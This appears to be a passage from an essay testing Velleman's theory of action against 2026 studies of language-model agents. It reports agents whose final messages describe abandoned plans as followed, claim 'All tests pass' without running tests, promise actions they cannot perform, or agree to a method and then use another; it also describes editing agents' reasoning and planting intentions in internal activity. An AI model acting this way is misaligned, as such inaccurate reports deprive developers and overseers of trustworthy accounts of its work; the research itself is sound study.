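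## Whether the plans that language-model agents state guide what they do

On Velleman's theory, what an agent does counts as action, and not as mere behaviour, only if its account of itself helps to produce it. Engineers can check this more easily for a language-model agent than for a person, because they can read the account, edit it and run the agent again. Velleman's conditions suggest asking four things about an agent that has written a plan:

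- Does it do what the plan says?
- Does it do so because of the plan, so that a different plan would have led to a different act?
- When two options are about equally good, does it choose the one that fits what it has already said about itself?
- Does it treat its own plan differently from one that somebody else has put into its memory?

A plan can match what an agent does without causing it, just as the phone's notice that it will shut down doesn't cause the shutdown. And if an agent would carry out any plan it found in its memory, then following its own plan isn't clearly a case of keeping its word.

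### Plans, logs and final messages

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Of these sessions, 83% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. A session can leave three records: the plans the agent wrote, its final message telling the developer what it did, and a log of its tool calls kept by the surrounding program.

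Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the records by reducing each one to a sequence of actions, which they sorted into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a function and run the tests, but the log shows two reads, an edit and another read. In its final message, the agent writes, "I updated the function and ran the tests."

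| Measure | What it counts | In the example | Average over sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order | 1 of 3, or 0.33 | 0.357 |
| Omission | Share of logged actions that the message doesn't refer to | 3 of 4, or 0.75 | 0.906 |
| Repair | Share of the message's steps that the plan contains in order, minus the share that the log contains in order | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.105 |

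The final messages mentioned only about one in eleven actions, partly because a typical log had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. On average, the agents skipped 27.7% of the steps they had planned. Skipping a step can be right, since an agent that finds the bug somewhere unexpected should change its plan. Developers were no more likely to later correct code from agents that had departed further from their plans.

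The evidence on whether agents correct their stories afterwards is more revealing. The final message resembled the plan more than the log in only 38.7% of the sessions. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this. Gilbert can keep his story and his life in agreement by doing what he said or by correcting the story afterwards. An agent that drops its plan and then describes its work as though it had followed the plan does neither. However, the measure of resemblance is coarse, because a message with four claims can receive only a few possible scores. A message can also resemble the plan and still be right about the result.

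Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model for two steps of the analysis and checked both by hand. The model extracted plans from the agents' text fairly well, but it was poor at judging whether the log supported the claims in final messages. On 99 claims, its labels matched a human coder's only 56% of the time. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, and the human coder 36%. For example, the human coder rejected "All tests pass" from an agent that had searched the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's labels, which marked 35% of all the claims as unsupported.

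These figures show how well plans and actions match, not whether the plans caused the actions. Almost any competent agent that has to fix a bug will read the code, change it and run the tests, whether or not it first writes that it will, so the plan and the actions may match because both suit the task. The six types are also too broad to reveal every departure from a plan. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still seem to have followed its plan.

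### Promises that nothing can carry out

On Velleman's account, when someone makes a decision, they announce an act that the announcement can help bring about. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured in *Empty Commitments* how often models announce acts they have no means of carrying out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow".

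Tang and colleagues gave four small, openly available models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When the models had no tools and no information about how they were running, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies the model promised something impossible, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not done, such as setting a reminder. The rate depends heavily on the requests. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of them from templates, and 51.7% of replies to these failed, compared with 26.2% of replies to requests taken from recorded commands to voice assistants. These two figures come from a set of replies twice as large, half of which the models wrote in the role of a customer-support agent. The model that labelled the replies also labelled somewhat too many of them as failures. If every label that human checkers would dispute was wrong, the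 overall rate would still be at least 31.5%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it also labelled the replies, including its own.

One version of the experiment resembles telling an agent that its booking tool no longer works. The researchers told the models that they ran only when the user sent a message, could not remember past conversations and could not contact anyone. The small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, and they more often told the user that they couldn't do what was asked. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell to 1.7%. So ignorance of their situation explains nearly half of the small models' failures, but not the rest, since these models kept making promises after being told that they couldn't keep them. Those promises can't be decisions in Velleman's sense, because the models did not write them for the effect they would have.

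When the small models had a scheduling tool, they could keep promises to act later only if they used the tool before their reply ended. In 7.6% of the cases that required the tool, they promised a later action without using it. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for more details. Telling the models how they were running did not reduce the overall failure rate in this setting.

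### Agreeing to do something and then not doing it

A model may also agree to do something it can do and then do something else. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin 2026), an auditor asks an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises them all with a single command. Shin reports that six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, never used the required method in 60 sessions. But he describes the prompt in those sessions as "check these files", which doesn't specify a method. When the prompt forbade reading the files in a batch, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, Llama 3.3 70B in 10%, and GPT-4o in none. The clearest evidence that models don't do what they say they will therefore comes from two models, both now old.

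Shin argues that a gap between what models say they will do and what they do is inevitable when developers reward them only for what they write. His argument shows at most that this kind of training can't distinguish a model that follows a method from one that merely says it will. Developers can make that distinction by also rewarding the right tool calls.

Carrying out a plan much later is harder than carrying it out at once. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, a model had to continue some everyday activity and decide whether any of its 81 tasks was due, such as taking medicine at nine or booking an appointment once a slot opened. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with penalties for missed tasks and for actions at the wrong time. The best of eight agent setups scored 65.1 on average, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 with it.

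In one set-up, the agent kept its own list of what it intended to do, much as Gilbert's narrative module keeps a story. The list raised the average score only from 60.0 to 62.8, mainly by preventing actions at the wrong time. It did not help with tasks the agents had to remember from one day to another. Across all eight models, agents with a list completed 21 of 56 such tasks, and agents without one completed 25. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that writing down an intention made the agents more likely to carry it out days later. The tasks came from a user, so the study tests whether agents do what they have taken on, not whether they keep to plans they made themselves.

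*TriggerBench* (2026) reports that models can retrieve a fact almost perfectly from a text of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but that their ability to act unprompted on something they were meant to remember drops sharply. A plan can therefore remain available in an agent's memory but have no effect when it should, which may be a bigger problem than forgetting.

Some agents also fail to give up plans that can't succeed, although Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment allows them to. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised the impossible problems in fewer than 10% of attempts. On the solvable ones, the best system succeeded 78% of the time when it had to write a complete plan first, but no system did better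 than 40% when it could act step by step. The agents acting step by step could also have written a complete plan and then carried it out, but they mostly acted without checking the current state of the problem.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A promise is also a prediction about oneself, and the small models that promised reminders were often wrong about what they would do. But even a model that predicted its behaviour perfectly might not be deciding anything. If a researcher asks a copy of the model, in a separate conversation, which train it would book, the answer can't influence the booking, so it is only a forecast, like the one Anna's sister makes about Anna's train. To study decisions, a researcher has to put the prediction where it can affect the act, and then vary the prediction.

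Separate questions can still show whether a model acts on what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. They asked it separately what would happen if it moved in each direction. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. Its answers also made it somewhat easier to predict when the model was about to go from preferring a good move to preferring a bad one.

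### Editing what the agent has written

To find out whether a plan influences an act, researchers have to change the plan and leave everything else the same. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out a procedure for this. Suppose an agent receives a question *q*, writes reasoning steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and gives an answer. The researcher replaces step *k* with a step *s*′ₖ that contradicts it, and the agent writes all the later steps again. The new answer is

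*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, *s*\*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*\*ₙ).

If the new answer always matches the old one, step *k* probably made no difference to the answer. If the answer changes more often than when the agent rewrites the later steps without any edit, the step had some influence.

Okcu and colleagues used a simpler version of this in their maze. At each position, gpt-oss-20b wrote out its reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers took a position where the model had chosen one move, inserted the beginning of its reasoning from a position where it had chosen another, and made it choose immediately. On average, it gave the move from the inserted reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and its original move only 13% to 17%. So the text strongly influenced the choice, even though it described a different position from the one the model could see.

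Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose a move. Typically, the move it preferred stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 cases the model also stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning, and in nearly all of them its preference had stopped changing earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. When the model wrote a sentence such as "I will go left", it was therefore usually reporting a preference it already had, and much less often making the decision.

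This doesn't refute the comparison with Gilbert, because Velleman identifies a decision with a belief, and a person can reach that belief before she says anything. But it does mean that researchers can't find the moment of decision just by looking for the sentence that announces it. The maze experiment is also limited because the model had no access to its earlier moves or reasoning at each new position, so it could not follow a plan from one move to the next.

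Inserted reasoning can sway some agents much more than others. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 choices in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Researchers gave a model a bad argument for the wrong action, presented as the model's own. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time before additional training and 28.25% of the time afterwards. Its own reasoning still mattered after training, because it chose correctly in 86.50% of cases when it could reason first and in 80.75% when it had to choose immediately. The small difference suggests that it could usually find the right action without writing out its reasoning, though reasoning may have changed more individual choices than the difference shows, improving some and worsening others.

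### Why a language model passes this test so easily

A language model's next words depend on all the text before them, so changing a plan in that text will usually change how likely each continuation is. Other kinds of text have the same effect, whether or not the model is acting as an agent. If the butler in a detective story resolves to poison the soup, a model is more likely to write that he poisons it than if he had resolved to steal the silver, but we wouldn't say that the model is keeping a resolution.

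Still, Gilbert's tendency to do what he says is just as mechanical. If a disposition to do what one says is only a tendency to do something more often after saying that one will, then many language-model agents have it. They therefore meet the easiest part of Velleman's requirements, that the agent sometimes acts partly because it has said in its story that it will.

However, a tendency to continue text in a likely way can lead to different behavior than a tendency to keep one's word. Suppose an agent's notes contain nine plans, each followed by a record of the agent doing something else, and the agent then writes a tenth. If it only continues the pattern, it will probably break the tenth plan too, but if it tends to keep its word, it should be more likely to carry the plan out.

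This test is not quite fair to Velleman, because he thinks people act out their ideas of themselves, as Lecky's poor speller did. An agent whose notes record nine broken plans could find that breaking a tenth fits its character. But then it should also foresee that it won't carry out the tenth plan, so it should not write it down as something it is going to do. The clearest evidence that an agent is disposed to bear out its word might therefore be that it stops announcing plans it has been failing to keep, or starts keeping them.

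Developers may already have trained some agents to stick to workable plans by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which is easier for agents that do so. Researchers can't tell whether this has happened by editing a single plan, because a system that merely continues text will also respond to the edit.

### Choosing between nearly equal options

Velleman expects an agent's story to make a difference mainly when its other motives are closely balanced. To apply this idea to probabilities, suppose that an earlier statement in favour of an option multiplies the option's odds by nine. The odds are the probability that the agent takes the option divided by the probability that it does something else.

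| Probability without the statement | Odds without it | Odds with it | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 8% |

The statement has the same strength in every row, but it determines the choice only when the options were already close. This is like adding a fixed amount to one of Gilbert's bids.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the maze. They interrupted the model's reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct, and made it choose. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model went on to make a different move in the original run.

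| Probability of the model's eventual move before the added sentence | How often it switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The added sentence had less effect when the model's preference was stronger, as Velleman would expect, but its effect was still large. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. When the model gave one move a probability of 95%, the second-favourite had at most 5%, so the added sentence had to change the ratio between them by a factor of at least 19 to make the model switch. It did so in more than half of these cases. A robot whose announcements affected its movements this strongly might go to the library even when its batteries were nearly flat.

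The experiment doesn't show that the model chose what fitted its account of itself, because the statement that a move is correct is closer to advice than to an announcement of what the model will do. The model also had no chance to keep reasoning and reject the suggestion.

A more direct experiment would have a train-booking agent choose between a quiet train and one with a café, with the same price and journey time. The agent's notes would say in some runs that it had been choosing quiet trains on this trip so that the traveller could work, and in others that it had been choosing trains with a café so that she could eat. If the notes affect the choice, researchers could raise the price of the train that matches them until the agent switched to the other. The price difference at that point would measure how strongly the agent's account of its earlier choices influences what it books.

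The researchers would have to rule out two other explanations. The agent might be using the notes only as evidence of what the traveller likes, so it should also have a separate, complete list of her preferences, which shows that she doesn't mind either way. It might also be copying its earlier choices regardless of the reason it gave for them. To check this, the researchers could tell it that the traveller has finished her work. An agent that copies would still pick the quiet train, even though the reason in its notes no longer supports that choice.

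### The agent's own plan and somebody else's

If an agent follows any plan in its memory equally readily, it is hard to say that it is keeping its own word. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice when someone has altered their reasoning. For half the problems, they changed the model's written reasoning, for example by adding an irrelevant step, deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning. They warned the models that this might have happened and asked whether it had.

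The models usually did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They often failed to notice even when half of their reasoning was missing. They were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests they were detecting oddities in the text rather than recognising their own work. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, because the companies don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

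Asking a model whether it has noticed a change is also imperfect. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to answer yes to such questions, and proposes altering a model's answer and watching how it reacts without being asked. Napa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by leaving the reasoning unchanged in half of the cases, so a model that always said yes would be right only half the time.

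Language models may distinguish their own text from other text without being able to say so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next token, using entropy, as they read different texts. Five models trained as assistants were each less uncertain when reading their own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. In one model family whose training stages could be examined separately, this difference was essentially absent after the model had learned only to predict text, and appeared when developers trained it to answer as an assistant. The difference was close to zero in very small models and grew with model size.

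G. and Lindsey also found that assistant models often settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer to an open-ended request. When the researchers started the answer on a different topic, the model's uncertainty rose. This is some evidence that a model can have a plan of its own, and that somebody else's opening words can conflict with it. But part of the effect seems to occur simply because a model becomes less certain after reading something it didn't expect. A model might therefore treat a very good imitation of its own text as its own.

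A further experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that models can judge whether they meant a word partly by their earlier internal activity. Researchers put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said that the word was an accident. The researchers then repeated the test, but first planted a pattern representing bread in the model's internal activity from before the reply. This time the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models. The experiment also shows how easily researchers can plant an apparent intention, much as the dean's brainwashers gave Beth new values.

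None of these experiments compares how often agents carry out their own plans with how often they carry out others'. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a method that could help. It gave agents part of an earlier run, including the tool calls and their results, as though it were their own history. One could similarly insert the same plan either as the agent's own writing or as another agent's, and test whether the agent followed it equally often in both cases.

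Even if an agent followed a plan that someone else had put in its notes, it might still be acting on its own decision when the plan really was its own. If someone forges an entry in Anna's diary saying that she will take the late train on Friday, she may well take it because she trusts her diary. This doesn't show that she never acts on her own decisions. How she responds when she learns that the entry is a forgery matters more. She should stop treating the matter as settled and choose between the trains for herself, though she might still choose the late one. Researchers could similarly tell an agent that a plan in its notes came from someone else. If it then weighed up the options again, but left its own plans alone unless something had changed, it would be treating its own plans as decisions and other people's as suggestions.
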